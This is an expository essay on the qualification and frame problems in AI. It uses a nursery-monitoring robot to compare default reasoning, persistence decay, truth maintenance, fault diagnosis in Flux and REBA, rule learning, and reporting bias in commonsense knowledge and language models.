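Vo and Foo (2005), in *Reasoning about Action*, offer an alternative based on argumentation, in which a program weighs sets of explicit assumptions against each other. They criticise Thielscher for attaching qualifications to an action as a whole. A shot at somebody in a bulletproof vest still makes a noise and empties the gun, so the vest should count against only the injury. The criticism is a little unfair, because weak qualifications can already express that some effects occur and others don't, but Vo and Foo do this more systematically. They give each effect an assumption that nothing prevents it, and each fact an assumption that it persists from one moment to the next. If pressing the button rings the bell and sends a message to the parents' phones, a flat battery in the bell gives the robot no reason to doubt that the message was sent.

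In this approach, a set of assumptions attacks another assumption if, together with the known facts, it implies that the other assumption is false. In the Yale example, the assumption that the gun stays loaded attacks the assumption that the victim stays alive, because shooting somebody with a loaded gun kills them. Nothing attacks the assumption that the gun stays loaded while its owner waits. The rival story keeps the victim alive by dropping this assumption. Vo and Foo prefer sets that drop as few unattacked assumptions as possible, which excludes the rival story. They still allow the robot to drop an unattacked assumption, which it must do if it sees the victim walking about after the shot. Their system also includes dummy actions, which stand for events the robot did not know about.

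### A breath at midnight

A baby can stop breathing without anyone having acted. If the monitor detects a breath at midnight, that is evidence that the baby is breathing then. From this, a simple persistence rule concludes that the baby is still breathing at one o'clock, and it supports the same conclusion about five o'clock just as firmly.

The robot does need to assume persistence, though. Pollock, in *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World* (1998), describes a robot that has to compare two meters but can look at only one at a time. When it turns to the second meter, it must assume that the first still reads what it read a moment ago. A nursery robot that turns its camera from the cot to the thermometer must make the same assumption about the cot.

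John Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, argued that a robot cannot learn from experience which things stay the same unless it already assumes that some do. To find out whether a cot stays put, the robot has to recognise it as the same cot on two occasions. It does so by features such as colour and shape, which it must assume are stable. A robot therefore needs a built-in presumption that things stay as they are. Experience can then refine that presumption, for instance by showing that some features change faster than others.

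Under Pollock's rule of temporal projection, believing that something is true at one time is a reason to believe it is true later, but the reason weakens as the interval grows. This weakening settles conflicts between old and new observations. Suppose the monitor detects a breath at midnight and reports at 12:50 a.m. that the breathing has stopped. The two observations support opposite conclusions about 1:00 a.m. If they were equally strong reasons, they would cancel out and the robot would have no opinion. Because the later report is only ten minutes old, it outweighs the earlier one, and the robot concludes that the baby is not breathing.

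The robot cannot carry every truth forward in this way. When the monitor detects a breath at midnight, it is also true at midnight that the baby is breathing or the kitchen is on fire. If the robot projects that sentence to one o'clock and then receives the report that the breathing has stopped, it will conclude that the kitchen is on fire. Pollock found this problem in a general form and responded by allowing projection only for suitable statements, which exclude those built with "or". He acknowledged that he had no theory of which statements are suitable, and added that proponents of other accounts of persistence had overlooked the same gap in theirs.

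*Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR* (Pollock, 2000) describes a program that applies these rules. OSCAR also gives knowledge about causes precedence over persistence, which is how it solves the Yale shooting problem. Persistence is a reason to think that the victim is still alive after the shot, but the program has a rule that a loaded gun kills, which defeats that reason. In a nursery, the robot would stop relying on a midnight temperature reading if it had information that somebody opened the window at 12:30 a.m. and that an open window cools the room.

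### How quickly support fades

In OSCAR, the strength of a projected conclusion depends on a decay value ρ, which is a number slightly below 1. After an interval Δt, the strength is

2ρ^Δt − 1

This has a simple interpretation. Suppose ρ is the chance that a fact which is true now will still be true one unit of time later, and that this chance is the same in every unit. The chance that it remains true for the whole interval is then ρ^Δt. Pollock's scale converts a probability p into a strength of 2p − 1, so certainty has strength 1 and an even chance has strength 0. The program stops projecting when the strength reaches 0, which happens when ρ^Δt = 0.5, or

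Δt = log(0.5) / log(ρ)

In 1998 Pollock set ρ at 0.999, a value he described as arbitrary, on a time scale that was also arbitrary. This puts the cut-off at about 693 units. If a unit is a minute, the breath at midnight supports conclusions about the baby until about 11:33 the next morning. At one o'clock, the chance that the baby is still breathing would be 94%, and the strength 0.88. If a unit is a second, the breath stops supporting conclusions less than twelve minutes after midnight, so the robot can conclude nothing from it at one o'clock.

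The formula in the 1998 paper was slightly different, (2ρ − 1)^Δt, and approaches zero without reaching it. It fits a fact that can become true again just as easily as it stopped being true, such as whether a light is on. It fits breathing less well, because a baby that has stopped breathing for an hour will not start again.

A designer could try to choose ρ based on how often things change. Suppose somebody moves the cot about once a month, and the chance that the baby stops breathing in any given minute is 1 in 10 million. Both figures are invented. The table uses the formula from 2000.

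| Fact | Chance of a change in one minute | ρ per minute | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollock's value, with a unit of one minute | 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 | 11.5 hours |
| The cot is by the window | 1 in 43,200 | 0.999977 | 3 weeks |
| The baby is breathing | 1 in 10 million | 0.9999999 | 13 years |

The robot can't use one rate of change for both the cot's position and the baby's breathing. Pollock allowed for this by letting knowledge of how likely a particular fact is to change override the general value of ρ. But the table also shows that babies stop breathing much less often than people move cots. Accurate rates would therefore let the robot rely on an old observation of breathing for far longer than on an old observation of the cot's position, even though the breathing is what it ought to check again.

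This is because decay measures only how likely a fact is to have changed. An even chance is a tolerable cut-off for the cot's location, because a robot that goes to the wrong side of the room will see its mistake and look around. For breathing, the cut-off should depend on the harm a mistake would do. With the penalties from the lost-signal example, the robot may rely on the last breath only while the chance that the baby has stopped breathing is below 1 in a million. At the invented rate, the chance reaches that limit after ten minutes. By one o'clock it is 6 in a million, so the robot is very probably right that the baby is breathing, but it should have checked on the baby five times since midnight.

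It seems better to keep the value of ρ for breathing accurate and set a separate limit on how old an observation may be. A much lower ρ would also make the robot check often enough, but the robot would then believe that babies stop breathing very often, and it might wake the parents because of that belief.

The calculation of ten minutes counts every check that finds an emergency as a success, even when the check comes too late to help. If help is useful only within two minutes of the last breath, a robot that looks every ten minutes would arrive in time for about one emergency in five. To arrive in time for all of them, it would have to look at least every two minutes, or 300 times in a ten-hour night.

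## How robots detect and repair a failed assumption

A robot may conclude from a baby's silence that the baby is fine, and therefore that it does not need to enter the room. If it then receives a report that the baby has stopped breathing, it should withdraw both conclusions but keep its unrelated beliefs, such as where it left the clean bottles.

Jon Doyle of MIT described a program for this bookkeeping in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). The program records the reason for each belief. A reason can list beliefs that the robot must hold and beliefs that it must not hold. For the baby, the record might be:

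| Belief | Robot must believe | Robot must not believe |
|---|---|---|
| The baby is silent | the microphone's reading is low | |
| The baby is breathing | | the baby is not breathing |
| The baby is fine | the baby is silent; the baby is breathing | |
| There is no need to enter the room | the baby is fine | |

"The baby is breathing" is an assumption, because the program believes it only in the absence of a contrary belief. When the monitor reports that the breathing has stopped, the program withdraws that assumption. It then withdraws "the baby is fine", which depended on the assumption, and then "there is no need to enter the room". The robot still believes that the baby is silent, because the microphone's reading hasn't changed.

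If the robot had a second reason to stay out of the room, such as a parent already standing by the cot, it would keep the last belief. The program also stores reasons that have failed, so if the monitor turns out to be faulty and the robot discards the monitor's report, it can restore the three withdrawn beliefs without deriving them again.

Repair is harder when a failed prediction depends on several assumptions than when a report contradicts one assumption directly. Suppose the robot presses the button for the bell beside the parents' bed, expects to hear it ring, and hears nothing. The button may have jammed, the bell's battery may be flat, or the robot's microphone may have failed. Doyle's program can trace a contradiction back through the recorded reasons to the assumptions behind it and withdraw one of them. This removes the contradiction, but the program may withdraw the wrong assumption.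 If it withdraws the assumption that the microphone works when the button has actually jammed, the robot will go on believing that it has woken the parents.

Once the robot has chosen an assumption to blame, it withdraws whatever depended on that assumption, makes a new plan and acts again. If the next prediction also fails, it repeats the process.

### Which assumption failed?

A robot can choose among possible causes by ranking them by likelihood. Martin and Thielscher, in *Addressing the Qualification Problem in FLUX*, do this in Flux, a programming language for robots that builds on Thielscher's theory of abnormalities with causes. A robot running Flux plans as if nothing will go wrong, then monitors each action as it carries out the plan. If every action succeeds, the robot does no extra reasoning. If one fails, the program goes back over the actions so far and drops one default assumption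 at a time until it finds one whose failure would explain the robot's observations.

In Martin and Thielscher's example, a robot can't move a block. Either the gripper is faulty or the block is stuck. The designer has given the gripper fault a priority of 10 and the stuck block a priority of 9, so the program considers the gripper first. The order can also depend on earlier explanations. They treat one stuck block as more likely than two gripper faults, so the program may replace an earlier explanation when something else goes wrong. The program then adds the fault to its description of the current state and plans around it.

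Martin and Thielscher tested the program on a Lego robot that delivered objects between "offices" on a cardboard floor plan, following black lines and looking for bright markers. In one case, when something seemed wrong, the program inferred that the robot had missed a marker much earlier. It then worked out the robot's true position and made a new plan. Martin and Thielscher defined only two kinds of abnormality and gave no success rates, so it is hard to judge how reliable the method would be elsewhere.

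In the nursery, choosing the most likely cause could be dangerous. When the breathing signal disappears, a sensor dropout is far more likely than an emergency, by about 100,000 to 1 on the invented figures used earlier. A program that looks for the most likely explanation first would conclude that the sensor had failed, record this as a fact and plan accordingly, perhaps leaving the repair until morning. If the program instead considered first that the baby had stopped breathing, it would bring back the false alarms of the closed-world assumption. The robot should therefore keep both explanations open until it has looked at the baby, but Flux stops searching after finding one explanation.

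### Revising a belief about the past

Another approach lets a program drop a default only when keeping it would cause a contradiction. CR-Prolog, an extension of answer set programming, does this with consistency-restoring rules. A program applies these rules only if its other rules contradict each other or the observations, and then it applies as few as it can.

*REBA* (Sridharan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses CR-Prolog in a system for robots that fetch things in office buildings. The robot assumes that a textbook is in the main library. If it isn't there, the robot assumes it is in the auxiliary library, and failing that, in the office. For each default, a consistency-restoring rule lets the program treat the book as an exception.

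Suppose the robot has no information about a particular textbook, so it believes by default that the book is in the main library. One time step later, it observes that the book isn't there. The program has no record of anybody moving the book and assumes that things stay where they are, so the belief that the book started in the main library contradicts the observation. The program therefore applies the consistency-restoring rule to the first default and treats the book as an exception from the beginning. The second default now applies, and the robot concludes that the book has been in the auxiliary library all along. If later observations rule out all three default locations, the robot concludes that the book is in the kitchen, the only place left in the example.

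These rules work for a book but would mislead a robot about a baby. Suppose the robot assumes at midnight, without a reading, that the baby is breathing, and a report at one o'clock says that the breathing has stopped. With no recorded event to explain a change, the program would conclude that the baby was not breathing at midnight either. If the monitor had detected a breath at midnight, the program could not resolve the contradiction, because its earlier belief would rest on an observation and not on a default it could give up. The designer would need to add "the baby stops breathing" to the events that can happen without the robot's knowledge.

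### REBA's experiments

REBA divides the reasoning between two parts, which Sridharan and colleagues call a logician and a statistician. The logician uses defaults to plan in terms of whole rooms. The statistician determines how to carry out each step with unreliable sensors and wheels. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when the state of the world is uncertain. To find a book in a library, the statistician divides the library into cells and calculates the probability that the book is in each one.

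When the statistician is sufficiently sure of something, for instance more than 90%, the logician treats it as certain. Mistakes can therefore build up, as in the lottery paradox. If the robot accepts statements with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − p₁p₂…pₙ

If a robot accepts ten independent statements that are each 90% likely to be true, the chance that at least one is false is about 65%. A robot that reasons with logic can withdraw a false belief when a later observation contradicts it, so a robot that fetches books can tolerate some of these errors.

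Sridharan and colleagues compared REBA in simulation with three alternatives, in trials where the robot had to find an object and move it to a given place:

| Alternative | How it differed from REBA | Result |
|---|---|---|
| POMDP-1 | It used only probabilities, without the logician. | REBA succeeded more often and needed fewer actions as the building grew. |
| REBA without defaults | It searched the closest location first. | REBA needed fewer actions. |
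| POMDP-2 | It gave each default a probability, such as 0.9 that a textbook is in the library. | The result depended on how well the probability matched the true locations. |

The first comparison used 1,000 trials for each building size, and the second used 10,000 for each number of rooms. The second result is unsurprising because a robot with information about where books usually are should find them faster than one without it.

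The comparison with POMDP-2 is the most useful for deciding between defaults and probabilities. Assigning higher probabilities to the default locations improved the robot's performance when every object was in its default location, but worsened it when none was, because the robot took longer to abandon its initial belief. When the probabilities accurately reflected how often the defaults held, POMDP-2 came close to REBA's success rate. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think defaults are better than accurate probabilities. The advantage of defaults is that nobody has to estimate the probabilities, which Sridharan and colleagues say takes a lot of time and effort and may have to be repeated when conditions change.

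They also ran 50 trials with a wheeled robot on two floors of a computer science department, including 15 rooms on one floor. In 15 pairs of trials with the same starting conditions, POMDP-1 took 1.64 times as long as REBA on average, so REBA reduced the time by 39%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0023). *KR3* (Zhang, Gelfond and colleagues, 2014), an earlier description of the system, reports the same 39% reduction and p-value, so this is one result published twice rather than a replication. A smaller robot acting as a butler in three rooms completed another 40 trials. In 15 pairs of these, POMDP-1 took 2.3 times as long as REBA.

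In one of the butler trials, somebody asked for a bag of crisps. The robot went to the kitchen, where a person had to put the bag on it because it had no arm. When it returned, it learned that it was carrying chocolates. It concluded that the person had given it the wrong bag and went back for the crisps. The robot recovered well, but the mistake took only a second trip to fix.

### Learning a condition nobody wrote down

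Flux and REBA can trace a failure only to assumptions that somebody has already written down. In *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, Mota and Sridharan (2020) had a robot learn missing conditions from its failures. The robot, a two-armed Baxter, stacked objects on a table. It started with some rules, such as "an object below another object cannot be picked up", but lacked others it needed.

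After each action, the robot compares the result with its prediction. If an expected effect doesn't appear, it infers that it may be missing a precondition for the action. If an unexpected effect appears, it infers that it may be missing a rule about what the action does. To find a missing precondition, it simulates the action from many different starting states and records whether the mismatch occurs in each. It then builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that separates the states with the mismatch from those without. The branches become candidate rules, and the robot discards any that lack support in new examples.

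Mota and Sridharan tested this by removing five rules, three of them preconditions and two about effects, and running the learning program 20 times. They measured precision, the share of learned rules that were correct, and recall, the share of missing rules that the robot recovered:

| Scoring | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference from the original rule counts as an error | 69.2% | 78.3% |
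| Unnecessary extra conditions are allowed | 96% | 95.1% |

Most of the errors under strict scoring were therefore rules with an irrelevant condition attached. For example, the robot learned that after putting an object down it no longer holds that object, provided it wasn't holding another object either. This rule is true but applies in too few cases. The more generous scoring is reasonable for stacking blocks, but an extra condition could be serious in a nursery. If the robot learned that a baby with a blanket over its face is in danger when the baby is wearing red pyjamas, it would miss the danger whenever the baby wore anything else.

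Mota and Sridharan tested the learned rules on 100 planning tasks based on images from the robot's camera and another 100 based on simulated scenes. The rules reduced the share of incorrect plans from 55% to zero for the real scenes and from 43% to zero for the simulated ones. However, 76% of the plans for the simulated scenes still had unnecessary steps or relied on an exception that didn't need to be assumed.

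These figures measure how well the robot recovered rules that its designers already knew and could express in its vocabulary. The decision trees can test only properties that the robot represents, such as an object's size or whether its surface is irregular. If nothing in the robot's database describes the colour of the baby's lips, the robot can't learn that blue lips are a bad sign.

The robot also gradually weakens a learned rule, and eventually deletes it, if it neither uses the rule nor learns it again. This helps remove mistakes, which are likely because about 15% of the time the robot misjudged how objects were arranged. But a rule about what to do when a baby stops breathing may go unused until there is an emergency. A designer would have to exempt that rule from deletion, or the robot might no longer have it when it was needed.

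### When the first failure is too late

When a robot drops a book or can't find one, it can use the failure to improve its rules and try again as often as necessary. If a baby stops breathing, the robot's first failure may cause irreversible harm. Even if the harm were reversible, one emergency would give the robot very little to learn from, and nobody would want it to wait for another emergency to learn more.

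Diagnosis can also take too long. *Artificial intelligence plus common sense* (2016), a press article from the Austrian Science Fund, describes delivery robots at Graz University of Technology that detect and correct false beliefs, such as a robot's belief that it is on the third floor when it is on the fifth. It reports that one robot worked for several days despite people playing tricks on it, but gives no figures. Gerald Steinbauer, who led the project, said his team lacked the computing power to test complex examples. According to the article, a robot that ran into a problem might need hours or days to solve it. A robot watching a baby cannot wait that long, so it has to call for help before it has found out what went wrong.

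Simulation avoids some of the harm, since a robot can drop a simulated block or lose a simulated patient without consequences. Mota and Sridharan's robot needed only an initial mismatch to start learning, and got the rest of its examples by simulating the action. The results for their incorrect plans are good evidence that this works for objects on a table. But a simulator can reveal only the dangers that follow from what its designers modelled. A physics engine can show a tower of blocks falling even if nobody wrote a rule about towers, but it won't show that a blanket over the face is dangerous unless somebody also modelled breathing.

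A designer can also penalize dangerous actions so that the robot avoids them before it has had an accident. Sridharan and colleagues suggest a large penalty for actions that take a wheeled robot near a flight of stairs, although they did not include one in their worked example. To set such a penalty, somebody has to know already that stairs are dangerous.

A simple backup controller can also protect a robot by taking over when a more complicated one gets into trouble. Lui Sha described this design, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The sophisticated controller normally runs the machine, while a monitor checks that the machine stays within limits from which the simpler, more trustworthy controller could still recover. If the machine is about to leave those limits, the simple controller takes over. The monitor can trigger this switch without identifying why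 the sophisticated controller went wrong.

In the nursery, the backup could be an alarm that sounds after a fixed number of seconds without a detected breath, whatever the robot has concluded from the silence. It would work even if nobody had listed the cause, such as an unusual illness or a toy in the cot. Choosing the number of seconds involves the same trade-off between false alarms and delay as counting missed breaths. The alarm would also miss dangers that don't affect breathing, such as overheating, unless somebody thought to add a thermometer with its own limit.

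## Where unwritten assumptions come from

A thermometer with an alarm limit protects a baby from overheating only because somebody knew that babies can overheat. Every exception in the robot's database likewise began as something a person knew. The robot can acquire the exception "unless the baby is not breathing" only if people write it down for the robot or the robot extracts it from what people have written for each other.

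### Writing it all down

Douglas Lenat's Cyc is the best-known attempt to hand-code common sense into a computer. It concentrates on facts that nearly everyone knows, and that experts therefore never mention when someone builds a database from their knowledge. Brachman and Levesque (2022), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, give as examples that someone who dies stays dead and that you can't pick something up unless you are near it. They describe Cyc as the longest continuously running project in AI. Cyc has accumulated millions of pieces of knowledge, and by 2019 it had more than 1,100 "heuristic reasoning modules", procedures for drawing conclusions from that knowledge. Lenat's published examples include complex inferences about *Romeo and Juliet*.

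Cyc's team could certainly enter the fact that babies have to breathe, but Brachman and Levesque judge that no system with robust, general common sense has come out of Cyc or similar projects. They were recommending a different line of research, so they aren't neutral, and they wrote before the current generation of language models. They did think Lenat's goal was sensible, since earlier expert systems failed on unusual cases partly because they lacked obvious facts.

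Facts entered by hand can also mislead when they are incomplete. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), repeat Lenat's remark that Cyc once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from that period in its database were famous. Similarly, a robot whose only records of silent babies came from hospital incident reports would conclude that silent babies are usually in danger.

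ConceptNet, another large collection of commonsense knowledge, is a network of short statements. One of them is that a baby sleeps in a crib. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *baby*, a web page about that statement, lists "be at crib" and "sleep" as related properties. All of this is true of most babies, but none of it would help the robot decide what silence means. Although ConceptNet may well cover breathing elsewhere, the robot would still need somebody to have connected silence, breathing and danger.

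The page also gives a score for the evidence behind each statement. The score for whether a baby can plausibly sleep is 0.22, but for a creature it is 0.03. These scores would make no sense as probabilities, since every baby is a creature. To correct such gaps, the page lists weighted rules, such as one by which anything typical of babies is at least plausible for creatures. So somebody has to write rules for correcting the evidence as well as collect the statements.

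### What writers leave out

Extracting knowledge from text takes much less work than entering it by hand. Many programs that do this rely on the idea that the more often people write something, the more likely it is to be true or common. Gordon and Van Durme questioned this idea and used the term "reporting bias" for the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them.

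They took their counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006. They also reported how often a program called Knext had extracted a matching claim, such as "a person may hug a person", from a different collection that included books, news, blogs and Wikipedia.

| Event | Mentions in web text | Claims extracted by Knext |
|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
| breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
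| inhaled | 984,613 | 5,617 |
| exhaled | 168,985 | 4,052 |
| was late | 368,922 | 31,168 |
| was on time | 23,997 | 14 |
| hugged | 610,040 | 11,453 |

In the web text, "murdered" appears almost four times as often as "breathed", although a person breathes around 20,000 times a day. "Inhaled" appears nearly six times as often as "exhaled", even though everyone who inhales also exhales.

The comparison between murder and breathing, now a standard illustration, is less robust than it looks. In the Knext column, breathing is ahead of murder. Gordon and Van Durme explain that Knext discards claims about murder that don't mention a victim. The web counts also cover only the past tense, and "breathing" is probably a more common word than "breathed". Lateness is a better example because it leads in both columns, by 15 to 1 in the web text and by more than 2,000 to 1 in Knext.

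Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias partly to the principle, described by the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers should give as much information as their listeners need and no more. This convention lets a babysitter assume that the parents would have mentioned anything unusual, and it works because she already knows what is usual. A program that learns from text has to learn what is usual from people who follow the same convention and therefore leave it out.

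Writers also leave out trivial facts, even rare ones. A report on a forest fire mentions the houses destroyed but not the chipmunks killed. Some knowledge hardly appears in text at all because people are born with it or learn it before they can talk, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once.

This bias affects the silent baby case, since hardly anyone writes that a sleeping baby was breathing, but people do write about babies who stopped. Text is therefore a poor source for the assumption that the baby is breathing and a fairly good one for the exception, if it is dramatic enough. Text is also a bad guide to how much weight the robot should give each danger. In the United States in 2006 there were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, yet plane crashes appear in the web text more than twice as often.

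A program can recover some of what writers omit from how they phrase things. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and "both my legs hurt" implies that a person normally has two legs. A nursery robot could similarly learn from "the baby went quiet, but she wasn't asleep" that quiet babies are often asleep. In "the baby stopped breathing for a moment", the word "stopped" implies that the baby had been breathing before. Gordon and Van Durme also suggested learning everyday actions from video, since nobody who writes that John entered the room adds that he blinked and breathed. They thought that none of these methods would remove the bias completely, and that at worst the bias might limit how much human knowledge anyone can learn from text.

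### Whether language models inherit the bias

A language model may learn facts that its training text rarely states, because it does more than count phrases. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) found that the models of the time did this to some extent, estimating common but seldom mentioned actions and properties better than the text alone would suggest. But the models also overestimated very rare events, amplifying the text's bias toward them. A robot with this bias would check on a sleeping baby too often.

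Later researchers concentrated on colour, which is easier to check. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* had compared models' answers to sentences such as "the … banana is tasty" with word pairs from Wikipedia. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) objected that Wikipedia has the same bias, and used people's answers as the true colours instead. Text was a worse guide to colour for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several. Grice's principle would predict this, because there is little point in mentioning a colour that never varies. Breathing is an extreme case, since every living baby does it.

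In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) noted that smaller models such as GPT-2 had repeatedly amplified reporting bias. They asked much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects, and the results suggested that size alone can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. This is encouraging but narrow, because the baby rule requires connecting several facts, not just knowing a single fact about a familiar object, such as the colour of a banana.

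*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that language models still have difficulty with rare events. The models correctly rate impossible events as improbable, because such events are almost absent from the training text. But they rate unlikely events as nearly as probable as ordinary ones, perhaps because unlikely events are newsworthy and appear in the text more often than they happen. A silent baby having stopped breathing is unlikely but not impossible, so it is the kind of event the models handled badly.

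All of these measurements are at least four years old, and current models are far more capable. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) covers models trained on captioned images, and its title implies that larger models won't solve the problem. Captions in more languages would help, because people from different cultures describe different features of the same picture. But the paper also raises the questions of whether everyone omits certain things and whether caption writers need explicit instructions to include them. The rise and fall of a sleeping baby's chest is probably one of them. Writing such instructions would again require someone to think of what is missing.

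### Rules about what matters

Even if people and text gave the robot an enormous list of exceptions, it would still have to decide which ones mattered tonight. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* illustrates this difficulty with three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but fails to infer that the bomb will come out with it.

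The designers build R1D1, which works out the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes when R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. So the designers build R2D1, which can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it to act, it explains that it is busy listing thousands of irrelevant implications to ignore, and the bomb goes off again.

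Dennett called all of this the frame problem, using the term much more broadly than McCarthy did. R1 overlooked a side effect, which McCarthy's successors would call a ramification. R2D1's problem is the most relevant to the baby, because a nursery robot that examined every possible exception in order to dismiss it would be no faster than one that checked them all.

One can turn this into an argument that no set of rules could ever be complete. To avoid checking everything, the robot needs rules about what is relevant. A rule to ignore colours works for pyjamas but not for lips, so the robot needs another rule that skin colour matters. That rule fails under a blue night-light, so the robot needs a rule about lighting. Each new rule is another commonsense generalization with unwritten exceptions. If the robot must check that a rule applies before using it, it has to consult another rule first,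 and so on without end.

The argument shows that a robot can't reach a conclusion if it must justify every step. A robot can still reach one by stopping at a default that it hasn't checked, though the conclusion may be wrong. R2D1's design was poor for a related reason. It had to work to ignore things, and ignoring something should take no work.

Dennett observed that people manage this constantly. When he makes himself a midnight snack, he doesn't consider whether mayonnaise dissolves knives, but he wouldn't eat the turkey if somebody told him it was poisoned. His behaviour depends on an enormous amount of information that he never consciously examines. He inferred that some fast, unconscious process must use this information, and that the process had better not consist of thousands of separate tests. He said he had no solution.

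Reporting bias may help a robot decide which possibilities are relevant. Gordon and Van Durme pointed out that how often text mentions something is a useful guide to which conclusions are worth drawing, even though it is misleading about the world. If a program learns that John is a person, inferring that he probably has a job is more useful than inferring that he has skin cells. A robot could start without rules of relevance by first considering the explanations of a baby's silence that people write about most. It would probably consider sudden infant death before a flat microphone battery. The battery is the likelier explanation, but this order is defensible because death is the greater harm.

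### Laws with unstated exceptions

Philosophers of science face the same difficulty with laws that hold "other things being equal". Economists say that when the price of bread rises, people buy less of it, other things being equal. But people may buy more if they expect a shortage, or if the price of rice has risen even more. Nobody can list all such circumstances, and adding "unless something interferes" leaves the law with almost no content, as it did with the baby rule.

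Some philosophers answer that such a law still has content if, each time it fails, there is independent evidence of what interfered. If bread sales rise after a price increase, the economist should be able to show, without relying on the sales figures, that there was something like a rumour of shortage. The baby rule passes this test because when a silent baby is not fine, a doctor can normally find a cause, such as a fever or a blocked airway.

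The test is more useful to the economist than to the robot because it applies after the law has failed. The economist can take time to explain last year's bread sales, but the robot has to decide while the baby is still silent whether anything is interfering.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that logic helps by letting programmers add exceptions to a default later, but that this does nothing to solve the deeper philosophical problems.

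### A theory that is easy to extend

*Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 2003) calls a formal language elaboration tolerant to the extent that it is convenient to modify a set of facts expressed in it when new phenomena appear or circumstances change. On this view, a programmer doesn't have to list every exception in advance, as long as new ones are easy to add.

The easiest change is to add a sentence, such as Overheated → Ab. The next easiest is to change a number, such as how many seconds without a breath set off an alarm. Adding an argument to a predicate is harder. If the family has twins, Silent has to become Silent(x), where x stands for a particular baby, and the programmer must rewrite every rule that mentions Silent. McCarthy tested the idea on about twenty variations he devised of the missionaries and cannibals problem.

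McCarthy thought that ordinary language, combined with human background knowledge, worked well for revising assumptions. A parent can tell a babysitter, "She's had some medicine, so she may be quieter than usual," and the babysitter will know which other assumptions to revise. He believed that human-level AI would need far more of this flexibility than the programs of his day had.

The reply addresses half of the problem. It makes a correction easy once somebody has thought of it, which is enough when a failure does little harm. But if a silent baby stops breathing for a reason that nobody has entered, the baby is in the same danger however easy the missing sentence would have been to add.

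### A smaller world

A designer could instead try to finish the list for one nursery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers who formalize planning problems normally choose a small, finite set of changeable facts. Ten yes-or-no facts about the baby and the room give 1,024 possible situations. A nurse could review them in a week and mark the ones that need attention, so the robot would have an answer for each.

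This makes the list complete only for the ten chosen facts. A danger that isn't among them, such as blue lips, doesn't appear in any of the 1,024 situations. The entry's author knew of no systematic account of how to choose the facts, so the designer still has to think of every kind of fact that could matter, though no longer of every exception.

Simplifying the nursery itself is safer. If the parents remove the loose blankets and toys from the cot, the robot doesn't need rules about them unless somebody puts one back. Brachman and Levesque observe that a lack of common sense may not matter in a program that only plays chess, because it deals only with a board and pieces. It matters a great deal in a self-driving car, which encounters dogs, bad weather and other drivers. A bare cot is closer to the chessboard, but the baby in it can still fall ill.

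### Keeping the logic separate

Logicians can also reply that Dennett's robots raise a different question from theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that some philosophers interpret the frame problem too broadly, as the problem of formalizing all of common sense. In its example, if you put $20 in your wallet and go shopping, you can assume that the money will stay there, but not if you leave it on the shop counter. A logic of action can't be expected to include everything people know about shops, but logicians can work out how a conclusion should persist and how new information should defeat it.

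Dennett anticipated the complaint. Hayes, who named the frame problem with McCarthy, had called the broader difficulty "the whole pudding". Dennett chose to write about the broader difficulty because he thought solving the narrow problem might only push it somewhere else. If so, he thought, the name "frame problem" should go to the part that remained.

Studying the logic separately from the knowledge it relies on is a justified research method. The Yale shooting problem was a real fault in the logic, and logicians could find and repair it without knowing anything about shops. But that doesn't make the knowledge less important. In the nursery, a robot with flawless logic would withdraw "the baby is fine" at the right moment only if somebody had connected the evidence to an exception.

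### The cost of a long list

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Charles Elkan with pointing out in 1995 that the qualification problem also raises computational issues. Some invented figures show how quickly the checking time can grow. If the robot has 10,000 possible exceptions and takes a thousandth of a second to rule out each one, it needs ten seconds. But two things that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, such as a warm room and a thick sleeping bag. Checking all of the roughly 50 million pairs of exceptions at the same speed would take almost 14 hours.

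Ginsberg and Smith (1987), in *Possible Worlds and the Qualification Problem*, argued that earlier formal solutions to the qualification problem had serious computational difficulties. They proposed linking each action to the constraints that could block it, so that a program can ignore the rest. For the baby rule, the robot might check only constraints on breathing, temperature and the microphone. This is a sensible way to save computation, but the robot then depends on whoever decided which constraints belong to which rule.

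In *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem*, Tenenberg and Weber describe the problem in terms of the preconditions an agent considers sufficient for an action to have its effect. This standard is easier to meet than a complete list, because the agent can consider a short list sufficient without believing it is complete. How short the list can safely be depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as in the calculation about lost signals.

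### Having facts and using them

Dennett's robot R1 had the fact that the bomb was on the wagon, but the fact didn't help it. Dennett concluded that information is useless to an agent that can't retrieve it in the time available. Brachman and Levesque draw a similar distinction between having facts and using them in their case against large collections of facts. They define common sense as an ability to "make effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" in pursuit of practical goals. Somebody who tells you to use common sense is asking you to apply what you know, not to recite obvious facts such as whether a grizzly bear weighs more than a wheelbarrow.

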